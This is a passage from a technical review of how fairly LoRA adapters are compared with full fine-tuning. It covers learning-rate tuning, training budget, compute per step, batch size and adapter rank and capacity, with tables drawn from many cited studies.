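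| Comparison | LoRA's best rate divided by full fine-tuning's |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, longer runs | about 10 |
| Thinking Machines, under about 100 steps | about 15 |
| *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | about 33 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 | 40 |
| Chen, Villar and Hayou, random B and zero A | about 1 for most models |
| Goel, A aligned with the first gradient | about 1 |

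The factor of ten is a sensible starting point for a search, but it was found with a particular initialization, scaling and run length. Using it without a sweep means assuming that the new set-up behaves the same way.

### A two-point gap that tuning removed

Alderete and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much the learning rate affects the comparison. The task was to classify user prompts as safe or unsafe. Their main comparison used a 400-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and is suited to classifying it. They put rank-16 adapters on every linear layer, which gave LoRA 8.1 million trainable parameters against 396 million for full fine-tuning. Each method was trained for one pass over the same 29,095 prompts, in 1,818 steps, with 15 seeds. They scored the models on 1,709 test prompts by averaging the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe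 prompts.

The first comparison used learning rates from earlier work that had found a tenfold ratio: 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63 and LoRA 82.57. The 90% interval for the 2.06-point lead was 1.17 to 2.95, which includes the two-point margin, so the result was inconclusive. It could still easily have been reported as a win for full fine-tuning, because the interval excludes zero and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run.

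Alderete and colleagues then trained each method at six rates, from one eighth to five times its preset rate, with five seeds per rate, and scored the results on separate validation data. LoRA scored between 86.3 and 86.9 at rates from one eighth to one half of the preset, but dropped to 83.6 at the preset rate and to 68.0 at five times the preset. Full fine-tuning varied much less. It scored between 85.9 and 86.8 at rates up to the preset and fell only to 83.2 at five times the preset.

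Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. The preset tenfold ratio was therefore correct, but the comparison was still unfair because the preset rates lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

With 15 seeds per method at the selected learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45 on the test set and full fine-tuning scored 84.07. The difference, full fine-tuning minus LoRA, was −0.37 points (90% interval −0.75 to 0.00), so the methods are equivalent at the two-point margin and also at a one-point margin. The standard deviation of LoRA's scores across seeds fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

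The published scores also show what would have happened if Alderete and colleagues had tuned only one method. A positive number in the table means full fine-tuning did better. The intervals for the two mixed cases are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| | Full fine-tuning at preset rate | Full fine-tuning at selected rate |
|---|---|---|
| **LoRA at preset rate** | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95), inconclusive | +1.50 (0.59 to 2.41), inconclusive |
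| **LoRA at selected rate** | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51), equivalent | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00), equivalent |

LoRA's gain of 1.88 points accounts for about three quarters of the change between the first and last comparisons. The rest comes from full fine-tuning, which scored 0.56 points lower on the test set at its selected rate than at the preset one. The validation curve for full fine-tuning is so flat near the top that noise probably mostly determined the choice between neighbouring rates. LoRA's final lead of 0.37 points is therefore no reason to think that it is the better method.

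The result covers one classification task and one small encoder, and Alderete and colleagues searched only the learning rate, with rank and α fixed. They did not run the full search on the matching decoder, a model that generates text word by word. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.75 points when a new output layer gave the verdict and by 2.65 points when the model wrote it as a word, but neither lead was conclusive. Halving LoRA's learning rate in the second case raised its score by 1.67 points, so an untuned learning rate probably explains at least some of that gap.

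The untuned baseline also affects another finding by Alderete and colleagues. Training the decoder with LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its score by 4.0 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning. But the verdict-only version could have gained 1.67 points from a lower learning rate alone, and nobody retrained the version with reasons at that rate. As they acknowledge, it is still unclear how much the reasons contribute.

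### Fixed rates in the LoRA literature

Lee and colleagues checked how often researchers tune the learning rate in 64 papers that propose an improvement to LoRA and compare it with ordinary LoRA on text-generating models. Most came from major conferences and journals, and ten were preprints. They counted a rate as tuned only if the paper tried at least three values for ordinary LoRA, so a paper that tuned its own method but copied the baseline's settings from earlier work did not qualify. By this standard, 46 of the 64 used a fixed rate. Only one paper varied learning rate, batch size and rank. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best score, so readers can't tell whether the search reached each method's best rate.

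Lee and colleagues retrained ordinary LoRA and nine of its variants on Qwen3-0.6B for mathematics, over three orders of magnitude of learning rate, with three runs per setting. At their best rates, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. Two of the variants, DoRA and LoFT, had originally been reported to improve results on commonsense questions, DoRA by 37% and LoFT by a further 40% over DoRA. When they trained all ten methods on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B, every method peaked at around 37% accuracy.

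Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show how using a fixed learning rate can determine which method scores higher. The scores below are for LoRA and PiSSA at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA, % | PiSSA, % | PiSSA's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
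| Each at its best rate | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A researcher who used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout could report that PiSSA improves on LoRA by half, but at 1.1 × 10⁻³ would find that PiSSA seriously hurts performance.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) independently found the same pattern in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covered 20 variants and more than 3,000 training runs. On GSM8K, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82. At 10⁻⁴, ordinary LoRA reached 75.51, and the best variant beat it by 0.08 points. He, Ye and colleagues attribute LoRA-GA's lead at the low rate to its initialization, which makes its first gradients about 100 times larger. This helps when the rate is very low, but ordinary LoRA catches up at a suitable rate. They used a single seed, so the ranking of methods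 within a few tenths of a point of each other means little, but seed noise is unlikely to explain an 11-point lead that disappears when the rate changes.

Both studies compare versions of LoRA with one another, and neither re-test includes full fine-tuning of these language models. The figure of 46 out of 64 therefore does not measure how often comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning used a fixed rate. The similar peaks also do not show that LoRA matches full fine-tuning, because most of the variants train a similar number of parameters under similar restrictions and could all fall short by the same amount. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on difficult programming and mathematics tasks.

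The sensitivity to learning rate does carry over to comparisons with full fine-tuning. If versions of LoRA that differ only in their starting values can need learning rates ten times apart, then LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes the weights directly, should differ at least as much. The studies also suggest that comparing each method at its own best learning rate can remove differences of several points, and Alderete and colleagues saw this when one of the two methods was full fine-tuning.

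### How tuning one method biases the result

The most common mistake is probably to take a working full fine-tuning script and switch on LoRA without changing the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab warns in its documentation that people who do this often conclude that LoRA works poorly. On Gemma-3-1B, at the settings in the table above, LoRA scored 20.46 at its best learning rate, 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, and 13.23 at a tenth of that rate. If LoRA were run only at the lower rate, a full fine-tuning baseline that only matched LoRA at its best rate would appear to lead by about seven points.

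The opposite error occurs when a researcher uses a rate that suits LoRA for both methods, or searches over rates for LoRA but copies the full fine-tuning baseline from an older paper. The search by Alderete and colleagues included a shared rate of 10⁻⁴, at which LoRA scored at least 86.3 on the validation data and full fine-tuning scored 83.2. So with the same model and task, LoRA leads by about three points at that shared rate, full fine-tuning leads by about two points at the preset rates, and the two methods are equivalent after tuning.

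Even when both methods use reasonable rates, trying more rates for one than for the other can create a difference. If a researcher tries one rate for the baseline and ten for the adapter, the adapter has more chances to get a rate near its best. Picking the rate on the test data also adds luck to the score, as it does with the choice of checkpoints. In an earlier search, Alderete and colleagues tuned the rate for LoRA only and scored each rate on the test set. LoRA appeared to gain between 1.04 and 1.34 points, but they calculated that choosing the best of several rates on the test set could produce a gain of 1.03 points by itself. They then moved the selection to validation data.

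### What an adequate sweep covers

Each method needs its own range of learning rates, wide enough that the score drops on both sides of the best one. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tried, the true peak may lie outside the range. Spacing also matters, because a grid with one rate per factor of ten could miss a peak like LoRA's on Gemma, where a rate about three times too high lowered the score from 20.46 to 13.33. Lee and colleagues tried four rates per factor of ten, and Chen, Villar and Hayou doubled the rate each time.

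Both methods need an equally careful search, because either can be more sensitive to the learning rate. LoRA had the steeper curve in the safety-classification experiment, but when Thinking Machines trained models by rewarding correct answers to math problems, LoRA did well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning.

The best learning rate can also change with the length of the run, the initialization, the scaling of the adapter or the batch size, so reusing a rate after changing any of these is another way of leaving it untuned. It can also depend on the measure of success. Chen, Villar and Hayou chose separate rates for the lowest training loss and for the best score on each task, since a rate that achieves one may not achieve the other.

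Sweeping only the learning rate may not be enough to tune LoRA. With Adam, four settings affect training: α, the starting size of the matrix A, and the learning rates of A and B. Thinking Machines show that only two combinations of these settings matter. The first, α × (A's starting size) × (B's rate), sets the size of the initial updates. The second, (A's starting size)/(A's rate), sets how many steps A needs to change substantially. Doubling α doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged, while doubling both learning rates doubles the first and halves the second. The two changes are therefore only roughly interchangeable, and a sweep over the learning rate can't vary the two combinations independently.

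It is unclear how much LoRA loses in practice when α is fixed and only the learning rate is tuned. Thinking Machines tried to improve on their standard settings and could not. But *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), which used the same two datasets and Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, reports that changing α reached lower losses than any learning rate could reach with α fixed. If that holds more widely, comparisons that tune only the learning rate understate what LoRA can do. A finding that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning would then be weaker evidence against it, but a finding that the two match would still hold as long as full fine-tuning was well tuned.

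The final scores should come from new runs at the selected rates, on data that was not used in the selection. Alderete and colleagues needed 60 runs for the search and another 30 for the final comparison, for a model of 400 million parameters. For a model a hundred times larger, the full fine-tuning half of that search takes the most compute, and researchers are most likely to cut it. Chen, Villar and Hayou suggest first finding the best rate for LoRA with a random B and a zero A, then using it for full fine-tuning. This reduces the resources needed for the search; in one of their experiments, full fine-tuning took more than twice the memory of a rank-256 adapter. However, their theory establishes only a necessary condition for the rates to agree, and RoBERTa-large was an exception. A researcher can centre the full fine-tuning sweep on the transferred rate, but still needs to test a few rates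 on either side of it.

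## Training budget: data, steps, batch size and compute

A learning-rate sweep finds the best rate for a run of a given length, but researchers still have to choose the length. Two methods can be several points apart after one pass over the data and score the same after eight, or the other way round. A match between an adapter and full fine-tuning therefore holds for a particular training budget, and researchers use at least four rules for making two budgets equal.

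### Four kinds of equal budget

- Equal examples: both methods train on the same examples for the same number of passes (epochs).
- Equal steps: both methods make the same number of updates.
- Equal compute: both methods use the same number of arithmetic operations.
- Training to the best score: each method runs until its score on held-out data stops improving, and the researcher compares the best checkpoints.

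The number of examples a run processes is the number of update steps times the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. If two methods use the same batch size, matching the number of examples also matches the number of steps. If one uses batches of 16 and the other batches of 64, the first takes four times as many steps to process the same number of examples.

Whether the examples are new also matters. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared LoRA training on repeated passes over 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 fresh ones, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. Using fresh examples lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

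Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) show how the budget can change the ranking in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 mathematics questions with worked answers, and trained a separate model for each number of passes over the data. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Passes | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning | Rank 256 minus full, points |
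|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 | −4.7 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 64.1 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 64.2 | −1.7 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 61.9 | +1.5 |
| 16 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 | −0.5 |

When both methods train on the same number of examples, full fine-tuning scores 4.7 points higher than the parameter-efficient method after one pass over the data and 1.5 points lower after eight. When each method trains to its best score, full fine-tuning is 0.8 points ahead. Each score comes from a single run tested on 1,319 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about two points from the choice of questions alone. The 1.5-point and 0.8-point differences could easily be noise, but the 4.7-point difference probably isn't.

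### What a LoRA step costs

To compare methods at equal compute, we need the cost of a step. Thinking Machines count the multiply-adds for one token and one N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning needs three products:

1. The forward pass multiplies the input x by W to get the output y, which takes N² multiply-adds.
2. The backward pass multiplies the gradient for y by the transpose of W to get the gradient for x, which takes another N².
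3. The backward pass also multiplies the gradient for y by x to get a gradient for every entry of W, which takes a third N².

LoRA freezes W, so it skips the third product. It still needs the second, because the gradient has to pass back through W to reach adapters in earlier layers. The matrices A and B have Nr entries each and need all three products, which adds 3Nr for each matrix. The totals are 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA and 3N² for full fine-tuning, so the ratio is

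2/3 + 2r/N

Compared with full fine-tuning at a width of 4,096, LoRA uses 67% as much compute per step at rank 16, 79% at rank 256 and 92% at rank 512. LoRA stops using less compute once the rank reaches a sixth of the width. At a width of 2,048, a rank-512 adapter uses 17% more compute per step than full fine-tuning.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) puts LoRA's compute per step at one third of full fine-tuning's, but that count omits the matrix product that carries gradients back through the frozen weights. Including it raises the fraction to two thirds, so at equal compute LoRA can run one and a half times as many steps as full fine-tuning, not three times as many.

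Using fewer operations also doesn't necessarily make training faster. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) derives the same two-to-three ratio for the main terms, but Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations of LoRA tend to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at a fixed batch size.

At equal compute, a low-rank adapter can train for about 1.5 times as many steps as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the extra steps lower the loss by about 58% as much as doubling the number of steps would. If the adapter's loss is higher than full fine-tuning's by less than that amount at equal steps, it will be lower at equal compute.

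This reversal occurs in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B to choose the next step of a proof and gradually raised how many steps it had to look ahead. The table gives LoRA's total at each stage divided by full fine-tuning's, so a number below 1 means LoRA needed less.

| Steps ahead | Updates, rank 8 | Compute, rank 8 | Updates, rank 64 | Compute, rank 64 |
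|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.64 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 96 | 1.59 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

At 128 steps ahead, the rank-8 LoRA adapter needed 56% more updates than full fine-tuning but 5% less compute. These results come from single runs. The adapters also used the settings from the full fine-tuning experiments, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so tuning those settings for LoRA would probably reduce the updates and compute it needs.

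Comparing methods at equal compute makes sense for someone choosing the one that needs less compute. An inference that the model already had the knowledge before fine-tuning depends instead on whether full fine-tuning reached its best possible score on this data. An adapter that takes longer to reach that score is still sufficient.

### Low ranks keep up, then fall behind

Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 for one pass over Tulu 3 and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. For each rank, they plotted the lowest loss achieved by any learning rate at each step. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve throughout. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then kept improving but more slowly. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown began.

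A match at one checkpoint may therefore vanish later in the same run. If an evaluator stops before a rank-4 adapter's learning curve separates from the one it shares with higher ranks, rank 4 looks sufficient, and so does every higher rank. The result is then weak evidence of how large a change to the model the full dataset would require.

High-rank LoRA also did not match full fine-tuning exactly. On a 1-billion-parameter model, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other. Thinking Machines suggest this may be random variation between datasets.

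The AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) saw the start of the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, adapters of rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning, while rank 4 showed the first signs of falling behind. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) trained adapters to answer questions about a set of documents from memory and found that the rank needed roughly doubled each time the number of documents doubled. The study tested at most 99 documents.

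A short replication cannot test for this. In its guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, Hugging Face trains a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter's reward curve matches full fine-tuning's for 500 steps, which is too few to show that the match lasts. It may well last, since Thinking Machines argue that this kind of training supplies very little information per attempt.

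### Continued pretraining and instruction tuning

Biderman and colleagues compared instruction tuning, in which the model learns from questions and answers such as those in MetaMathQA, with continued pretraining, in which it learns from ordinary text. Their continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python code or mathematical web pages. For models trained this second way, the table gives scores on HumanEval (short programming problems) for code and on GSM8K for mathematics.

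| Tokens, billions | Code: full | Code: rank 256 | Code: rank 16 | Math: full | Math: rank 256 | Math: rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 21.8 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 23.8 | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 26.3 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

In mathematics, the rank-256 adapter scored 1.2 points above full fine-tuning at 2 billion tokens and 9.1 points below it at 20 billion. The original model scored 14.5, and full fine-tuning had gained only 1.3 points by 2 billion tokens, so the apparent match came when there was little gain for the adapter to match.

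On code, LoRA's deficit at rank 16 grew to 10.1 points with more data, but at rank 256 it peaked at 5.9 points at 4 billion tokens and narrowed to 3.9 by the end. Some of the code deficit may come from the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues report sweeping rates for both methods, but they list 10⁻⁵ for both in their settings for continued pretraining on code, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate.

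The gap between the methods was much smaller with instruction tuning. On code, rank 256 scored 49.8 after four passes, and full fine-tuning reached its best score, 49.7, after eight. Lower ranks still fell well short. After four passes, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7.

Later work has mostly kept this division and explained it better. Thinking Machines agree that LoRA does worse when training resembles pretraining, and attribute this to datasets that contain more information than the adapter can store. On the smaller datasets typical of fine-tuning, they found that high-rank LoRA did not consistently do worse than full fine-tuning once they had tuned the learning rate and put adapters on every layer.

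*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that LoRA did slightly but consistently worse than full fine-tuning. After one pass over 5,000 examples, LoRA's validation loss was never lower than full fine-tuning's in 72 matched comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The LoRA adapters had 3% to 13% as many parameters as the model, so the result does not carry over to very small adapters.

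### Batch size

Thinking Machines also found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when batches were large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss was close to full fine-tuning's at a batch size of 32, and the gap shrank as training went on. At larger batch sizes the gap persisted, and it grew with the batch size whatever the rank. A higher rank should have helped if the adapter had been too small. Thinking Machines suspect that LoRA's matrix product BA is harder to optimize than a full matrix. An evaluator who trains with large batches could easily mistake the gap for evidence that the task needs a larger change to the model.

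Part of the penalty may come from too few steps. One pass over 10,000 examples takes about 312 updates at batch size 32 but only 39 at 256, and LoRA starts slowly. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary LoRA on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples, retuning the learning rate for every batch size. With one pass over the data, batch size alone moved GSM8K accuracy by more than ten points, and large batches did badly. When they instead fixed the number of steps at 200, larger batches did better, up to a threshold, because training used more data. So the apparent effect of batch size can reverse depending on whether a study fixes the number of passes or the number of steps.

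Batch size also changed which LoRA variant performed better. PiSSA beat MiLoRA at large batch sizes and lost to it at small ones, and the original MiLoRA experiments used smaller batches than the original PiSSA experiments. Ordinary LoRA beat both when each method used its best batch size.

Lee and Lee found a range in which increasing the batch size did no harm, so they dispute the rule that smaller batches are always better for LoRA. The pattern barely changed with rank or model size, but larger batches worked with larger datasets, so a batch size chosen on a small pilot dataset may be wrong for the full one. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Gemma-3-1B, where LoRA reached about 20% at batch sizes up to 128 and declined from 256 onwards, even with a retuned learning rate.

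Neither of these two studies tested full fine-tuning, so the evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to batch size than full fine-tuning comes mainly from Thinking Machines' experiment on one small dataset.

### Why short runs favour a finding of sufficiency

An adapter is more likely to look sufficient after a short training run than after a long one. Before the first update, the adapted model and the fully fine-tuned one are identical. Early in training, even a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity for what the model has learned so far, and full fine-tuning may be well short of its best score. The gains are also small, so a margin fixed in points is easy to meet.

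A short budget can also count against an adapter, because adapters can learn more slowly than full fine-tuning. After one pass over MetaMathQA, a rank-256 adapter was almost five points behind, and further passes closed most of that gap. Biderman and colleagues found that repeating a modest dataset helped the adapter catch up, but that it fell short when trained on billions of new tokens. A short budget therefore favours the claim that an adapter is sufficient mainly when the adapter learns quickly but would run out of capacity with more training. To check for this, a researcher can add data and training until full fine-tuning's held-out score stops rising, then test whether the adapter matches it.

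Different metrics can stop improving at different points in training. In the *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* experiments with 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest by about two passes through the data and then rose for both methods, while another model's grades for the outputs held steady or improved through eight passes. A researcher who chooses checkpoints by loss may therefore stop both methods before their best task performance, and one method may lose more performance than the other.

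Both methods also need the same stopping rule. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that LoRA fails to learn multi-step procedures. On a travel-booking task graded from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning scored 4.11, while LoRA adapters of ranks 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54. They ran full fine-tuning for 20 passes over the data and selected the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which came at the fourth pass. They also list 20 passes for LoRA but don't mention selecting a checkpoint, although its held-out loss was lowest at the third pass. If they scored the final adapters, they compared overfitted models with full fine-tuning's best checkpoint.

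Dennis and colleagues argue that a different learning rate would not have helped, because LoRA had already converged. But convergence at one learning rate shows only that training longer at that rate would not help. LoRA's deficit is large and recurred in two other domains, so it may remain in a fairer comparison. For now, it is weak evidence that low-rank adapters cannot learn procedures.

### Baselines copied from other papers

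A full fine-tuning score copied from another paper reflects that paper's training budget. Biderman and colleagues reached 64.2 on GSM8K by fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA, while the original MetaMath paper reports 66.5 for the same model and dataset. Biderman and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in settings. The original run used three passes over the data, batches of 128 and the AdamW optimizer, whereas theirs used one to sixteen passes, batches of 768 and a different optimizer.

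The two full fine-tuning scores differ by 2.3 points, almost three times the 0.8-point gap between the best rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning in the same study. Against the copied score, the adapter would trail by 3.1 points. Copying would have made LoRA look worse here, but a weaker published baseline could just as easily have made it look better, as may have happened with RoBERTa in 2021.

Researchers copy baseline results largely because full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports that small batches perform at least as well as large ones for the same compute, and that full fine-tuning with small batches and a memory-efficient optimizer takes about as much memory as LoRA. So for many models, a researcher with enough memory to train the adapter can probably run the full fine-tuning baseline too.

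## Adapter size: rank, model width and where the adapter sits

The inference that a model already had a skill depends first on the adapter matching full fine-tuning, which can be tested if the learning rate and training budget are fair. It also depends on the adapter being too small to have stored the skill. Papers usually give an adapter's size as its rank or as the percentage of the model's parameters that it trains, but neither number measures how much the adapter can store.

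### Rank 8 at different widths

A rank-8 adapter on a square weight matrix of width d has 8(d + d) = 16d parameters. The matrix has d² weights, so the ratio of adapter parameters to matrix weights is 16/d.

| Width | Weights in the matrix | Parameters at rank 8 | Share of the matrix | Rank needed for a 2.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 589,824 | 12,288 | 2.1% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 65,536 | 0.39% | 43 |
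| 12,288 | 151 million | 196,608 | 0.13% | 128 |

The first width is RoBERTa-base's and the last is GPT-3's. From the first to the last, the rank-8 adapter grows 16-fold while its share of the matrix shrinks 16-fold. GPT-3 also has eight times as many layers, so with the same placement its whole adapter has 128 times as many parameters. It therefore has far more capacity to store new information, even though its smaller percentage makes it look more restrictive.

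Whether an adapter could have stored a skill depends on its absolute number of parameters. Its size as a percentage of the full model matters for memory and compute use. Whether it could reproduce the change that full fine-tuning makes to a matrix depends on how its rank compares with the rank of that change.

### How many bits an adapter can hold

A common conversion from parameter count to storage capacity is two bits per parameter, from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2025). They trained language models from scratch on biographies of fictitious people and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to recall the facts as well as it did. Models of many sizes peaked at about two bits per parameter.

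The figure applies when the model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures it was about one bit. Compressing the trained models to four bits per parameter lowered the figure to 0.7. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. These experiments trained every weight of a new model, so applying the result to an adapter on a pretrained model is an extrapolation. They also measured only facts, and it is much harder to say how many bits a skill such as algebra takes up.

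Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can predict it only by having stored it. The amount stored is 704 minus the number of bits needed to encode the sequence with the trained model's predictions. They used datasets of several sizes and took the largest total stored from any one dataset as the adapter's capacity. The table gives results for a model with 2.2 million parameters. MLP layers process each position in a text separately, and prompt tuning trains extra input vectors and leaves every weight frozen.

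| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Rank-1 adapters on the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models reached 2.5 and 2.0 bits per parameter, respectively, and were still improving when training stopped. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable estimate of a rank-1 adapter's capacity, though an ordinary fine-tuning run is much shorter and would store less.

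In these measurements, each parameter stored more at higher ranks. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that total storage grows with rank, but that lower ranks can store more per parameter. The results may differ because of the amount of data used. If a dataset is too small to fill a high-rank adapter, dividing the amount stored by the number of parameters understates how much each parameter can store.

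Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can store plenty of information without any help from pretraining, which is their most important result for the inference to existing knowledge. A rank-16 adapter on a frozen, never-trained random network at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on a pretrained copy, because the random network's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Even the rank-1 adapter on the smaller Qwen model, about 0.1% of the model's size, memorized about 1.4 million bits of random tokens that the model can't have known beforehand.

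### A rank-1 match in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. They chose Llama because Qwen's developers had included pretraining data that improves mathematical ability, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder dataset, where adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace when each used its best learning rate.

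Thinking Machines had expected this result from comparing the number of bits an adapter can hold with the number that training supplies. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so at two bits each it can hold about 6 million bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If the grade on each answer supplies one bit, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, roughly a nineteenth of what the adapter can hold.

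The argument for one bit per answer starts from the form of the update. For each answer, training computes the direction that would make the answer more likely and multiplies it by the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that problem. The direction depends only on the model and on what it wrote. Everything the update reveals about which answers are correct must therefore come through the advantage, however large the model is. One bit is also the most that a right-or-wrong verdict can carry. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries

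−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and zero if the model always fails. At a constant 10%, the MATH run would have supplied at most about 150,000 bits.

The rank-1 match is good evidence that capacity was not the limit in this run. But we should expect an adapter with room for everything the rewards could convey to match full fine-tuning whether the training elicited a skill or taught one, so the match doesn't show which happened. The 320,000 bits are also not negligible, since they equal 40 kilobytes, or as much as 7,000 words of plain text.

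A better argument for existing knowledge in this experiment is that the model learned at all. A model that never solves a problem gets the same score every time and learns nothing, so this one must have been able to solve some of the problems at the start. The argument doesn't depend on the adapter, so it applies to full fine-tuning too.

Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data for a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. They trained the same adapter either on the answers or by reinforcement learning. Training on the answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, and none of the eight-digit identifiers in a second version. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters and the larger set of secrets totaled about 950 bits, so size can't explain the failure. The model rarely or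 never guessed a secret, so it was rarely or never rewarded for one.

Random codes are an extreme case, because nothing the model knows helps it find the answer. Other skills can grow in steps that the model already takes occasionally, and after many steps the model may solve problems that the original would almost never have solved. The bits argument limits how much the verdicts contributed to this, but does not show how much of the result the model had at the start.

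Thinking Machines would have needed an adapter with fewer than about 160,000 parameters to test whether capacity matters on MATH, and a rank-1 adapter on every layer is much larger than that. Researchers can restrict capacity further by training a random selection of parameters, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, or by building adapters smaller than rank 1, as in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

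### When a higher rank does worse

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, using eight different adapter ranks. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

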